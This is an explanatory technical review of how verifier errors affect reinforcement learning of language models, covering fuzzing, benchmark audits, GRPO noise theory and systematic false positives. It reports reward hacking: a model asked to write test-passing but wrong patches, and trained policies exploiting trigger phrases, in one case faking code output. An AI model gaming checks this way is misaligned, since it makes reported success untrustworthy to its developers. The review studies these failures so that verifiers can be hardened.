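The cascade rejects an answer of 1,001 when the reference is 1,000, because the relative error of 0.001 is ten times the limit. It accepts 10,001 for a reference of 10,000, since the relative error is then exactly at the limit of 0.0001. By the same formula, it would accept any whole number within 100 of a reference of 1,000,000.

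Xin tested 1,287 answers that were off by one. The cascade rejected all 1,081 with a reference answer below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with a reference answer of 10,000 or more. The other three checkers accepted none of the 1,287. The cascade's overall false-positive rate of 16.0% is the share of large reference answers in the sample, so it could be zero on grade-school problems with small answers and close to 100% on problems about national budgets.

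### Fuzzing a verifier before training

Fuzzing, another method from software testing, automatically runs software on many generated inputs to look for failures. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applied it to verifiers for arithmetic answers, tool calls and short Python functions. The tool calls were requests in JSON for a program to act, such as by scheduling an event.

Ray's failure model centres on false positives because a policy can exploit one without seeing the verifier's code. Once the policy produces an output that the verifier wrongly accepts, the reward makes it more likely to produce that output again.

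The template that generates each response also sets its correctness label. Ray ran the responses through two verifiers, one with deliberately inserted faults and one with stricter checks. He measured the two error rates, how often the verifiers disagreed, and how often the faulty one accepted a response that the strict one rejected. An engineer can find a missing check directly from those last cases. The table shows averages over ten runs.

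| Task | Wrong responses per run | Accepted by faulty verifier | Accepted by strict verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 120 | 83.2% | 0% |
| Tool calls | 500 | 86.9% | 0% |
| Python functions | 100 | 55.7% | 0% |

These rates don't estimate how bad real verifiers are, because Ray inserted the faults and designed the test responses to trigger them. The zeros in the last column are also weak evidence, because the sets of tool calls and Python functions contain no correct responses, and a verifier that rejected everything would score 0% on them. A smaller test with 20 Python programs is somewhat better in this respect, since the strict verifier accepted all four correct programs and rejected all 16 wrong ones.

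The study is more useful for showing which repairs matter. Ray added checks one at a time and counted the wrong responses that still passed. In arithmetic, requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced the count from 100 to 28 out of 120. A check for contradictory final answers removed none of those 28, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed them all. For the Python functions, judging only returned values and not printed text cut the count from 55 to 26 out of 100, and adding hidden tests brought it to zero. The reduction attributed to each check depends on the order in which the checks were added, because a later check can remove only the wrong responses that earlier ones missed.

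Ray also ran some of the responses through existing open-source software. Math-Verify accepted all 40 correct arithmetic responses and 10 of 60 wrong ones. All ten mentioned the reference value without marking it as the final answer, and Ray treats them as a mismatch between Math-Verify's rules and his own stricter ones. A checker built on SymPy, a symbolic algebra library, accepted the 40 correct responses and no wrong ones. Ray presents this as a trade-off, since the SymPy checker accepts fewer responses and can read fewer formats, but in this sample the only additional responses it rejected were the ten wrong ones. A third program, which checks the structure of JSON messages, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it had failed to parse any of them.

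In the last experiment, simple optimisation programs chose among a fixed pool of response templates and received the verifier's reward. On arithmetic with the faulty verifier, one program reached an average reward of 0.97, while the strict verifier accepted only 17% of its responses. When the strict verifier supplied the reward, both figures were 0.91. This confirms that reward feedback steers selection towards false positives when they are available. Ray didn't train a language model, and the pool already contained exploitable responses, so the experiment can't show whether a real policy would find them.

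A response with no content is known to be incorrect, so it doesn't need a label. Gupta and Joshi report that some model-based verifiers accept such responses, in some cases most of the time.

### Wrong programs that pass the tests

Unit tests can be checked with a program known to be wrong, which plays the same role as a changed answer. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for such programs for the tasks in two software repair collections. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks taken from real bug reports in open-source Python projects, and researchers use it mainly to evaluate models. R2E-Gym has thousands of similar tasks and is used for training. In both, the model writes a patch, which is a change to the project's code, and the patch succeeds if it passes the project's tests.

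Rajan asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that would pass the tests while behaving incorrectly, then ran the real tests on each patch. On SWE-bench Verified, the model had up to three rounds, and from the second round it could use records of earlier failures. A task counted as hackable if at least one patch passed.

In the June 2026 version of the paper, 14 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks were hackable, which Rajan reports as 28.5%. The model hacked nine of the 14 in the first round. On R2E-Gym, where the model had one attempt per task, 4 of 16 usable tasks were hackable, or 25.0%. With samples this small, the usual 95% intervals are about 18% to 42% for SWE-bench Verified and about 10% to 50% for R2E-Gym. The sampled SWE-bench tasks come from only 2 of the benchmark's 12 projects.

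Running the tests proves that a patch passes, but not that it is wrong. An equivalent fraction is correct by arithmetic, whereas these patches are wrong only if the model did what it was asked. Rajan argues that the 25.0% is a lower bound because further attempts could only find more hackable tasks, but this holds only if every patch already counted is wrong.

The figures also describe tasks rather than responses. A task counts as hackable if a capable model, trying to cheat, succeeded at least once in a few attempts. A policy trying to solve the same task may rarely or never write a patch that cheats.

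Rajan tried to close this gap with the published results of 134 models and agents on the same 49 tasks. Among tasks that human developers had rated as similarly difficult, pass rates were 14.14 percentage points higher on the 14 flagged tasks than on the other 35. Rajan takes this as a sign that models pass flagged tasks with wrong patches. But no one checked those patches, and lenient tests also let more correct patches through. The flagged tasks may also be easier in ways that the difficulty ratings missed. Because all 134 results come from the same tasks, anything unusual about the 14 flagged ones would affect almost every model's pass rate. The reported interval of 11.80 to 16.48 points doesn't account for this.

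Repairing weak tests can introduce new errors. Rajan had a language model write extra tests to block the wrong patches and had another model judge whether they would work. The judge rated 10 of 11 tasks as repaired. When Rajan ran a sample of eight approved tests, only one worked as intended, and six failed on the reference fix. The reference fix should pass by construction, so a test that rejects it must be faulty or require something the task does not.

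Rajan then ran every new test on the reference fix before consulting the judge. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the reference fix. After Rajan discarded these and let the model try again, 9 of 11 tasks were classed as repaired. The check is easy to run and catches the worst tests, but it misses any that accept the reference fix and reject other correct solutions.

### Agents that do more than the task asks

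An agent working in real software can complete its task and also change something nobody asked it to change. Program specifications distinguish the postcondition (what must become true) from the frame condition (what must stay the same). In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) tested whether verifiers check both.

AppWorld simulates everyday apps, which agents control through programming interfaces. In WorkArena, agents use a browser to complete office tasks in ServiceNow, a business software platform. Researchers have used both for training and evaluation. Abrich took correct runs produced by the benchmarks' reference solutions and edited them by hand. Some edits left out part of the work or entered a wrong value, and others added an unrequested change. He then ran each edited solution and checked the stored data before applying the verifier.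 This adapts mutation testing, in which programmers plant faults in a program to see whether its tests detect them.

The separate check of the data matters because an edit may have no effect. In one AppWorld task, an agent must send payment requests to colleagues who have not paid for a dinner. The correct run sends three requests. Repeating the last one creates a fourth, which is a real error, but in many other tasks the app ignores a repeated command. Abrich therefore counted a false positive only when the data showed the unwanted effect.

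| Edit | AppWorld: runs | AppWorld: false positives | WorkArena: runs | WorkArena: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | 168 | 0 | 93 | 0 |
| Unrequested change | 48 | 6 | 36 | 36 |

The verifiers rejected 252 of the 261 runs with the first kind of edit. The edit was harmless in the other nine because the field it skipped already contained the requested value. The verifiers also rejected all 118 runs that correctly completed a slightly different task, such as one with another amount or recipient.

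The repeated command added data in only 15 of the 48 AppWorld runs, so the check could detect unwanted changes only in those 15. AppWorld's tests missed six of these 15 changes. All six false positives come from two task templates with three variants each, so they amount to two separate faults. The tests for these templates matched the new records with the expected ones but never counted them. Abrich added a count for each template, and the repaired tests rejected the six duplicates and accepted the six correct runs.

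WorkArena's verifier relies on a script in the web page to detect changes to fields outside the task, and the script's record usually disappears when the agent submits the form. When Abrich called the verifier once after submission, it accepted all 36 runs that filled in an extra field. When he called it after every field entry, it caught 16 of 24. A version that stored the record outside the page caught all 12 runs he tried. Abrich had planned 84 runs instead of 36, but the rest failed for technical reasons, so the result covers 12 fields in two kinds of form.

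The contrast between the two kinds of edit doesn't prove that side effects are the verifiers' only weakness. Abrich read their code before writing the edits, so the faults he found partly reflect where he looked. He also runs a company that makes tools for checking what automated actions have changed.

In training, these false positives would give a run with a duplicate request the same reward as the correct run, so GRPO would neither encourage duplicate requests nor correct a policy that already makes them. Abrich identifies three published training methods whose reward formulas would treat the two runs alike. All three use AppWorld's 90-task training set, which includes the three payment tasks.

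### What reviewers find by reading the tests

OpenAI audited two coding benchmarks in 2026, mainly by having software engineers inspect the tasks. The results depend on human judgement, so they have the weaknesses of labels, but they cover tests that are too strict, which Rajan's method cannot find. A wrong patch can reveal that tests are too lenient, but finding overly strict tests requires a correct solution that differs from the reference, or a person who can see that such a solution would fail.

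OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the task description never mentioned. For example, one test file imported a function by a name the solver could not have known. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and 5.1% had other faults.

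The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model often failed them. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the unaudited tasks may contain more. This selection would also have left out most tasks with lenient tests, because those are easy to pass. The audit therefore doesn't contradict Rajan's finding of false positives on the same benchmark, and the two percentages can't meaningfully be added.

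Strict tests can also reward knowledge of a project rather than skill. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible as described. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled a parameter from the project's release notes that the task description didn't require. A model without that knowledge would have failed the tests even if its solution had been correct.

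OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of longer tasks, as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for two separate reviews. In the first, AI agents that could run the code examined the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken (27.4% of all public tasks). In the second, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and 249 were classed as broken (34.1%).

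The two methods differed most on lenient tests. Engineers named these as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, or about 69, and the agents in 4.1%, or about 30. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true figure could be higher. Even the engineers' 9.4% is well below Rajan's rates for SWE-bench Verified. This may be partly because the tasks differ, and partly because noticing that a test looks incomplete is different from having a model search for a patch that gets past it.

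### How often a policy produces the tested cases

Tests by construction give the verifier's error rate for each kind of input. An error rate for training also depends on how often the policy produces each kind. If w_k is the share of the policy's correct responses written in form k, and f_k is the verifier's rejection rate for that form, then

false-negative rate = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + … .

Xin measured the f values, but the mix of forms came from the audit's list of transformations. Math-Verify's default configuration rejected 37.2% of the rewrites that changed whitespace or punctuation. If half of a policy's correct answers had such variations, as in the audit, they would add about 19 percentage points to the false-negative rate. If 2% had them, they would add 0.7 points. The audit can't give a lower bound in general on the false-negative rates measured on real responses, although Xin suggests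 it does. Other researchers have put those rates near 38%, but the plain-expression configuration rejected 46% of the rewrites within its contract.

The mix also changes during training as the policy adapts to the verifier, but the results of a test on constructed cases stay the same.

There is little evidence on how often the tested cases occur naturally. Abrich searched 249 published AppWorld runs in which an agent had created a payment request. In 29 of them the agent repeated the request with the same contents, and in 6 the database ended up with two identical requests. All 29 runs failed their tests, mostly for reasons other than the repeated request, so none is an example of a duplicate earning an undeserved reward. The runs also come from tasks outside the training set, so they can't show how often this would happen during training.

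Even when a policy produces such cases, the damage may be small. Gupta and Joshi report that weak test suites inflated the training reward in Zhang's training experiment but had no effect on held-out accuracy.

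## Random verifier errors and Youden's index

A verifier's two error rates can predict its effect on training if its errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether a response is correct. The two rates are then the probability that the verifier rejects any given correct response and the probability that it accepts any given wrong one. Most real errors also depend on other features of the response, but random errors are simple enough to analyse mathematically. Researchers can also create them at any chosen rate by randomly flipping some of a trusted verifier's verdicts.

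### How J scales the training signal

Youden's index, J, is 1 minus both error rates, or equivalently

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate.

A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that accepts correct and wrong responses equally often has a J of 0, whether it accepts 10% of both or 90% of both. J is negative if the verifier accepts wrong responses more often than correct ones.

Let c be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong response earns a reward with probability equal to the false-positive rate. A correct response earns one with probability 1 minus the false-negative rate, which is the same as the false-positive rate plus J. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, write both cases as one equation:

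expected reward = false-positive rate + J × c.

GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward. If the policy's accuracy is a, the mean is on average the false-positive rate plus J × a. The subtraction cancels the false-positive rate and leaves J × (c − a), which is J times the signal a perfect verifier would leave. For example, with a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.3, J is 0.6 and 60% of the signal remains.

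### Why equal J does not mean equal learning speed

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which depends on the two error rates separately. Rad and colleagues show that the average advantage of correct responses exceeds that of wrong ones by

advantage gap = J / σ, where σ = √(q(1 − q)) and q = false-positive rate + J × a.

Here q and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward. The table applies the formula to a prompt on which 90% of the policy's responses are wrong.

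| Verifier | J | Average reward | Standard deviation | Advantage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3.33 |
| False-positive rate 0.1, false-negative rate 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 1.64 |
| False-positive rate 0.3, false-negative rate 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 1.25 |

Both imperfect verifiers have the same J, but the one with fewer false positives gives a gap about 30% larger. When most responses are wrong, false positives increase the spread of the rewards more than false negatives do, and a larger spread makes each advantage smaller. If 90% of the responses are correct, the verifier with more false positives has the larger gap, 1.64 compared with 1.25.

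These values assume a very large group. In a group of eight, the rewards are sometimes all the same and produce no update. If those groups are counted as zero, the average gaps in the example fall to about 1.31 and 1.14, so the choice between the two verifiers matters less.

Some training methods avoid this dependence. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that random errors multiply Dr. GRPO's expected gradient by exactly J, regardless of how the errors are split between false positives and false negatives.

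### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad and colleagues use the advantage gap to model how a policy changes over many updates. In their simplest version, the share of wrong responses to a prompt falls at a rate proportional to

(J / σ) × a² × (1 − a)².

The sign of J therefore determines whether accuracy rises or falls. When J is above 0, wrong responses gradually disappear. When J is 0, the policy drifts without improving on average. When J is below 0, wrong responses replace correct ones and accuracy collapses. The formula also gives no change when a is 0, because the policy never produces a correct response for the algorithm to reinforce.

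Rad and colleagues summarise the case of positive J as "rate, not fate", meaning that random errors slow learning but do not change where it ends. They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. This is only a rule of thumb, because the slowdown also depends on σ. In the example above, J is 0.6, yet learning is initially 2.0 or 2.7 times slower than with a perfect verifier, depending on the kind of error. The slowdown also grows as the policy approaches perfection. The remaining share of wrong responses eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, if there are no false negatives, but only in proportion to 1/t if there are any.

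To test the model, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, using 10,239 problems and groups of eight rollouts. They flipped unit-test verdicts independently for each rollout and ran each condition five times, for 1,410 steps. Qwen initially solved 12.8% of the 594 validation problems. The table's last column uses their formula to estimate the initial advantage gap in a group of eight, on a prompt that Qwen solves 12.8% of the time.

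| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training | Change in points | Estimated initial gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 | 2.26 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 | 1.38 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 | −0.19 |

The results follow the sign of J, and the estimated gaps put the six conditions in the right order. The collapse at −0.1 is much larger than expected from its small gap. Rad and colleagues suggest a possible reason: as the policy gets worse, it may write responses that exceed the length limit and automatically receive 0, which would add false negatives and lower J further.

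The two runs with a J of 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to the late-stage rates, but according to those rates, the verifier without false negatives should have done better, and it did worse. The initial gap explains the result better, because the policy was wrong most of the time throughout training. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show that false positives do more harm when a policy is usually right.

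The experiment also can't confirm that runs with a positive J all end at the same accuracy. Training stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisier runs were still behind.

### Conflicting results on tolerance

Other experiments appear to disagree about how much random error a policy can tolerate. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) report small losses even when they flipped 30% of rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for 40% of questions and still raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 4.82% to 72.02%. Without flips, training raised it to 75.85%. El Mansouri and colleagues, by contrast, found losses of up to 30.7 points.

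| Study | Policy and task | Rewards flipped together | J | Points lost compared with clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, Python | All responses in a group | 0.4 | about 2 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, Python | All responses in a group | 0.2 | 8.3 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, Python | None (each response separately) | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | All responses to a question | 0.2 | 3.8 |
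| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | None (each response separately) | 0.7 | 5.9 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | None (each response separately) | 0.1 | 30.7 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | None (each response separately) | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, MATH | None (each response separately) | 0.3 | 27.4 |

The results conflict partly because the amounts of noise differ. The loss of 30.7 points occurred with a false-positive rate of 0.4 and a false-negative rate of 0.5, so J was only 0.1. But J doesn't explain the whole conflict, since the last two rows have the same J and benchmark but different results.

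Plesner and colleagues' favourable result is also less certain than their title suggests. With 20% of groups flipped, the average of two late evaluations was within 1 point of clean training, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. They evaluated every run on the same 90 problems, and the interval doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

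Some of the improvement in their runs did not depend on the flipped verdicts. A response without a properly marked block of code received a penalty of −0.25, which the researchers never flipped. When they flipped the verdicts for half the groups, J was 0, yet the average best score was still 0.60, compared with 0.49 before training and 0.90 after clean training. The policy could presumably still learn from the penalty to finish its responses and mark its code.

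### Flipping a whole group or one response

If all the rewards in a group flip from r to 1 − r, every advantage keeps its size and changes sign. Suppose this happens with probability p, and A is the correct advantage. The average advantage is then

(1 − p) × A − p × A = (1 − 2p) × A.

Since both error rates equal p, J = 1 − 2p. The standard deviation of the rewards doesn't change, so the signal is multiplied only by J.

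Flipping the rewards of individual responses separately usually does more damage than flipping those of whole groups. On a prompt that the policy solves 10% of the time, flipping each response's reward with probability 0.1 reduces the advantage gap to about 62% of its clean value. Flipping whole groups at the same rate reduces it to 80% on average. Separate flips also create updates where there should be none. If all 16 responses in a group are correct, a whole-group flip gives them all a reward of 0 and the policy does not change. With separate flips, there is an 81% chance that at least one correct response gets a lower reward than the others.

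Plesner and colleagues' results fit this explanation. With a flip rate of 10%, Qwen3 8B's best score was 0.891 when they flipped whole groups, 0.864 when they flipped single responses, and 0.854 when they flipped individual unit-test results. GLM4 9B, a model from another developer, also did worse with separate flips than with group flips. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

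In another experiment, Plesner and colleagues varied the false positive and false negative rates separately but still applied each kind of error to a whole group. Either kind alone makes every reward in the group the same, which removes the update, and both together reverse every advantage. Swapping the two rates leaves the probability of each outcome unchanged, so this group-level experiment can't show which kind of error is worse, whereas the one by Rad and colleagues can.

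### Training budget, KL penalty, clipping and model

Slower learning lowers the final score only if training stops before the policy levels off. Plesner and colleagues trained on 374 problems and had visited each about 33 times by step 260. They drew new random flips at each visit, so mistakes on a problem could partly cancel out. Rad and colleagues visited each problem only twice. At a J of 0.3, their policies achieved 23% to 40% of the gain from clean training, as one would expect if the runs needed more time.

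GRPO's KL penalty, which discourages drift from the reference model, can make some of the accuracy loss from random errors permanent. Training settles where the penalty balances the reward signal, and random errors weaken that signal. Both Rad and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues show that the policy then settles at a lower accuracy than it would with clean rewards, however long training continues.

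The size of this effect depends on the strength of the KL penalty. For a policy that starts at 30% accuracy and a verifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.3, El Mansouri and colleagues' formula for GRPO gives a final accuracy of about 54% with clean rewards and 44% with noisy ones when the penalty coefficient is 2, which is very strong. With a coefficient of 0.01, it gives more than 99% in both cases. In this idealised model, a weak penalty therefore can't account for a large loss, so the training budget and other settings are more likely causes. Rad and colleagues and Plesner and colleagues used no KL penalty.

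The studies also differ in their use of clipping. Plesner and colleagues used it throughout. Gupta and Joshi note that El Mansouri and colleagues ran their main experiments without it, and that restoring it in a short test raised the result under noise by about 6 points. Rad and colleagues calculate that clipping has almost no effect on the average direction of learning when steps are small. In practice, it may still limit the damage from a batch with many wrong verdicts.

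The effect of noise also depends on the model, in ways that J doesn't predict. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 30% of questions. J was still 0.4, so Rad and colleagues' analysis would predict only slower learning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) likewise states that gains from noisy rewards on Qwen2.5 don't carry over to Llama or OLMo, a family of open models. But Qwen models are not always more tolerant. In El Mansouri and colleagues' MATH experiments, Qwen3-4B lost 27.4 points and Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2, though Llama's loss could also be small because clean training had improved it little.

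### Using measured error rates to correct the reward

If a verifier's error rates are known, the equation for the expected reward can be solved for correctness. Cai and colleagues call the result the backward correction:

corrected reward = (observed reward − false-positive rate) / J.

With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.3, the corrected reward is 1.5 for an accepted response and −0.17 for a rejected one. Correct responses have a 70% chance of acceptance and wrong ones a 10% chance, so their corrected rewards average 1 and 0 respectively, the same rewards that a perfect verifier would give.

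Dividing by J makes the individual rewards noisier. With error rates of 0.4 and 0.5, J is 0.1, and the corrected rewards are 6 and −4. They still average 1 for a correct response, but their standard deviation is 5, compared with 0.76 in the previous example. The trainer would need about 43 times as many correct responses to estimate that average as precisely.

Ordinary GRPO cancels the correction because its normalisation step undoes any subtraction of a constant or division by a positive number. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their correction after this step. El Mansouri and colleagues either use Dr. GRPO or divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would have been without errors.

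With Dr. GRPO and one pair of error rates for all prompts, the false-positive rate cancels when the trainer subtracts the group mean. The correction then only multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which gives the reward more weight relative to the KL penalty. At a J of 0.7, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's GSM8K accuracy from 59.84% to 71.04%, well above the 65.69% from clean training. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as a form of regularisation, but the extra weight on the reward could also explain the gain over clean training. A clean run with the same extra weight would help to separate the two explanations. At a J of 0.1, the correction recovered only 3.6 of the 30.7 points lost.

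The error rates also need to be measured, which becomes harder as J shrinks. El Mansouri and colleagues derive a sample size, proportional to 1/J², that guarantees an estimate of J within a chosen relative error. To estimate J within 10% of its true value with 95% confidence, their formula requires about 2,400 correct and 2,400 wrong responses when J is 0.6, and about 88,000 of each when J is 0.1. The formula is conservative, so smaller samples may often be enough.

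In their tests with real reward models, El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates from 747 correct answers and 747 that they had corrupted. The correction improved GSM8K accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points with Dr. GRPO. A policy's mistakes may be easier or harder to detect than corrupted answers, so the estimated rates may differ from those during training.

Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction, which avoids dividing by J and needs only the false-negative rate. It replaces the advantage with a weight equal to that rate for an accepted response, and to that rate minus 1 for a rejected one. The average weight is 0 for correct responses and −J for wrong ones, so the policy learns by moving away from wrong responses. To estimate the false-negative rate during training, they send a random sample of the rule-based verifier's rejections to a small language model and count how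 many it accepts. This count omits correct answers that both verifiers reject, and wrong answers that the small model accepts inflate the estimate.

Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues' corrections improved on an ordinary rule-based reward by 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. They also note that researchers have not yet tested either team's corrections against false positives that a policy can learn to exploit.

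## Systematic verifier errors and the limits of a benchmark score

A policy cannot change its chance of benefiting from a random verifier error by wording its responses differently. Real verifiers also make systematic errors, which recur on certain prompts or on responses with certain properties. A policy can learn to produce or avoid those properties.

Suppose two verifiers both accept every correct response and 10% of a policy's wrong ones. One picks the 10% at random. The other accepts a wrong response only if it contains the phrase "as required", which appears in 10% of them. A test on these responses would give both verifiers the same false-positive rate and J (0.9), but they would affect training differently. The first gives every wrong response a 10% chance of a reward, whatever its wording. Under the second, GRPO makes the phrase more likely, because wrong responses that contain it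 are rewarded and the others aren't. Once 60% of the policy's wrong responses contain the phrase, the second verifier's false-positive rate is 60%, although its code hasn't changed.

Systematic false negatives push the policy away from the kinds of answers the verifier wrongly rejects. If a verifier rejects correct answers written as decimals, the policy gets more reward by writing fractions, and the false-negative rate falls as it switches. The policy can't avoid the error when it depends only on the prompt. If a verifier rejects every answer to geometry problems, rewording won't help, and the policy learns nothing from those problems.

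### Delay, plateau and collapse

The earlier arithmetic experiment, in which a verifier accepted near misses, was one of a series. Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums of three to six decimal numbers, adding one kind of error at a time to the verifier's otherwise correct verdicts. The main runs used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four rollouts per problem.

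The table gives each model's accuracy on 500 further problems.

| Error planted in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong responses at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct responses at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct responses that contain a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
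| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues classify the outcomes by how the oracle reward changes during training. In a delay, the reward lags behind clean training but ends at a similar level. In a plateau, it rises and then levels off too low. In a collapse, it falls. Random errors and systematic false negatives caused delays, while systematic false positives caused plateaus or collapses. "Delay" may be too mild a label for one case. With a verifier that rejected half its correct responses, OLMo3-7B was still 13.5 points behind clean training, and the experiment doesn't show that it would have caught up.

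An extreme false-negative rate did not stop the models from learning. One verifier rejected every response in English, so at first it rejected nearly all the correct ones. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its responses. Both models then improved at the arithmetic task.

The two keywords had very different effects because the policies learned different habits along with them, which the verifier rewarded equally. With "Certainly", a policy opened its response with the word and then worked through the sum as before. With "python", it wrote Python-like code instead of doing the arithmetic, and made up the output because it could not run the code.

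A plateau also left most of the policy's ability intact. When Qwen trained with the "Certainly" error had 16 attempts at each problem, it solved 90.0% of the problems at least once, compared with 91.0% after clean training, but it solved them less consistently. Some of the consistency gained in training can also be gained by lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output less random. Doing so raised the untrained model's accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3%.

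The pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But all of these runs used the same arithmetic task, with errors that the researchers designed.

### Conditional advantage and trigger frequency

To explain why one keyword led to a plateau and the other to a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t, the feature that sets off the false positive:

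C(t) = average of A* over the responses that contain t.

Here A* is the advantage a response would receive from a verifier that never errs. Suppose one of four responses is correct. Its true advantage is 1.73, and the others have −0.58 each. If the correct response and one wrong response contain the trigger, C(t) is (1.73 − 0.58) / 2, or about 0.58. If only wrong responses contain it, C(t) is −0.58. A positive C(t) means responses with the trigger tend to be better than the others.

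The researchers sampled 10,240 responses from the untrained model and looked for three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained a separate OLMo3-7B policy for each of about 60 phrases, with a verifier that accepted any response containing the phrase. Four of these runs show the range of results.

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
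|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

When the conditional advantage is positive, the phrase becomes more frequent and accuracy rises. Accuracy then stalls once nearly every response contains the phrase and earns the reward. This happened with both the common and the less common phrase.

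When the conditional advantage is negative, the outcome depends on how common the phrase is. Responses containing a common phrase receive enough undeserved rewards for the phrase to become dominant. The policy trained on "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions without ever answering. A less common phrase disappears as correct responses, most of which don't contain it, become more frequent.

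Gupta and Joshi summarise this by saying that the loss of accuracy follows the product of the conditional advantage and the initial frequency. The four examples don't fit that rule, because the loss is about 0.9 at a product of −0.017, small at −0.008, and above 0.2 at 0.011 and 0.033. It is safer to treat the sign of the advantage and the frequency as separate facts about a trigger.

The experiment also provides little evidence about truly rare triggers, because even the less common phrases appeared in about one response in 20. Eighteen of the runs hit a time limit before completing their planned 300 steps, partly because some collapsing policies produced very long responses.

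### Why the initial error rate was a poor guide

The phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of responses from a model that was wrong 84% of the time, so the verifier's false-positive rate was initially about 13% to 15% and J was about 0.86. Training on this verifier destroyed the policy. The verifier that accepted half of all wrong responses at random had a J of 0.5, yet training on it produced an OLMo policy with 87.4% accuracy. Rad and colleagues link the direction of learning to the sign of J, but their analysis assumes random errors. Here, the initial J no longer described the verifier once the policy had changed.

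A second comparison rules out the kind of trigger as the explanation. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the true answer and restricted it to overestimates. This lowered its initial false-positive rate, but the restricted verifier trained worse policies, especially with OLMo. Aiming at the true value is still a good strategy when near misses on both sides earn a reward, but rewarding only overestimates gives the policy a reason to aim too high.

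The outcome also depended on the policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote the word "python" during training, so the error that ruined the other two models had no effect on it. But with the "Certainly" error, its performance levelled off much lower than theirs. An error rate measured on one model's responses could not have predicted both results.

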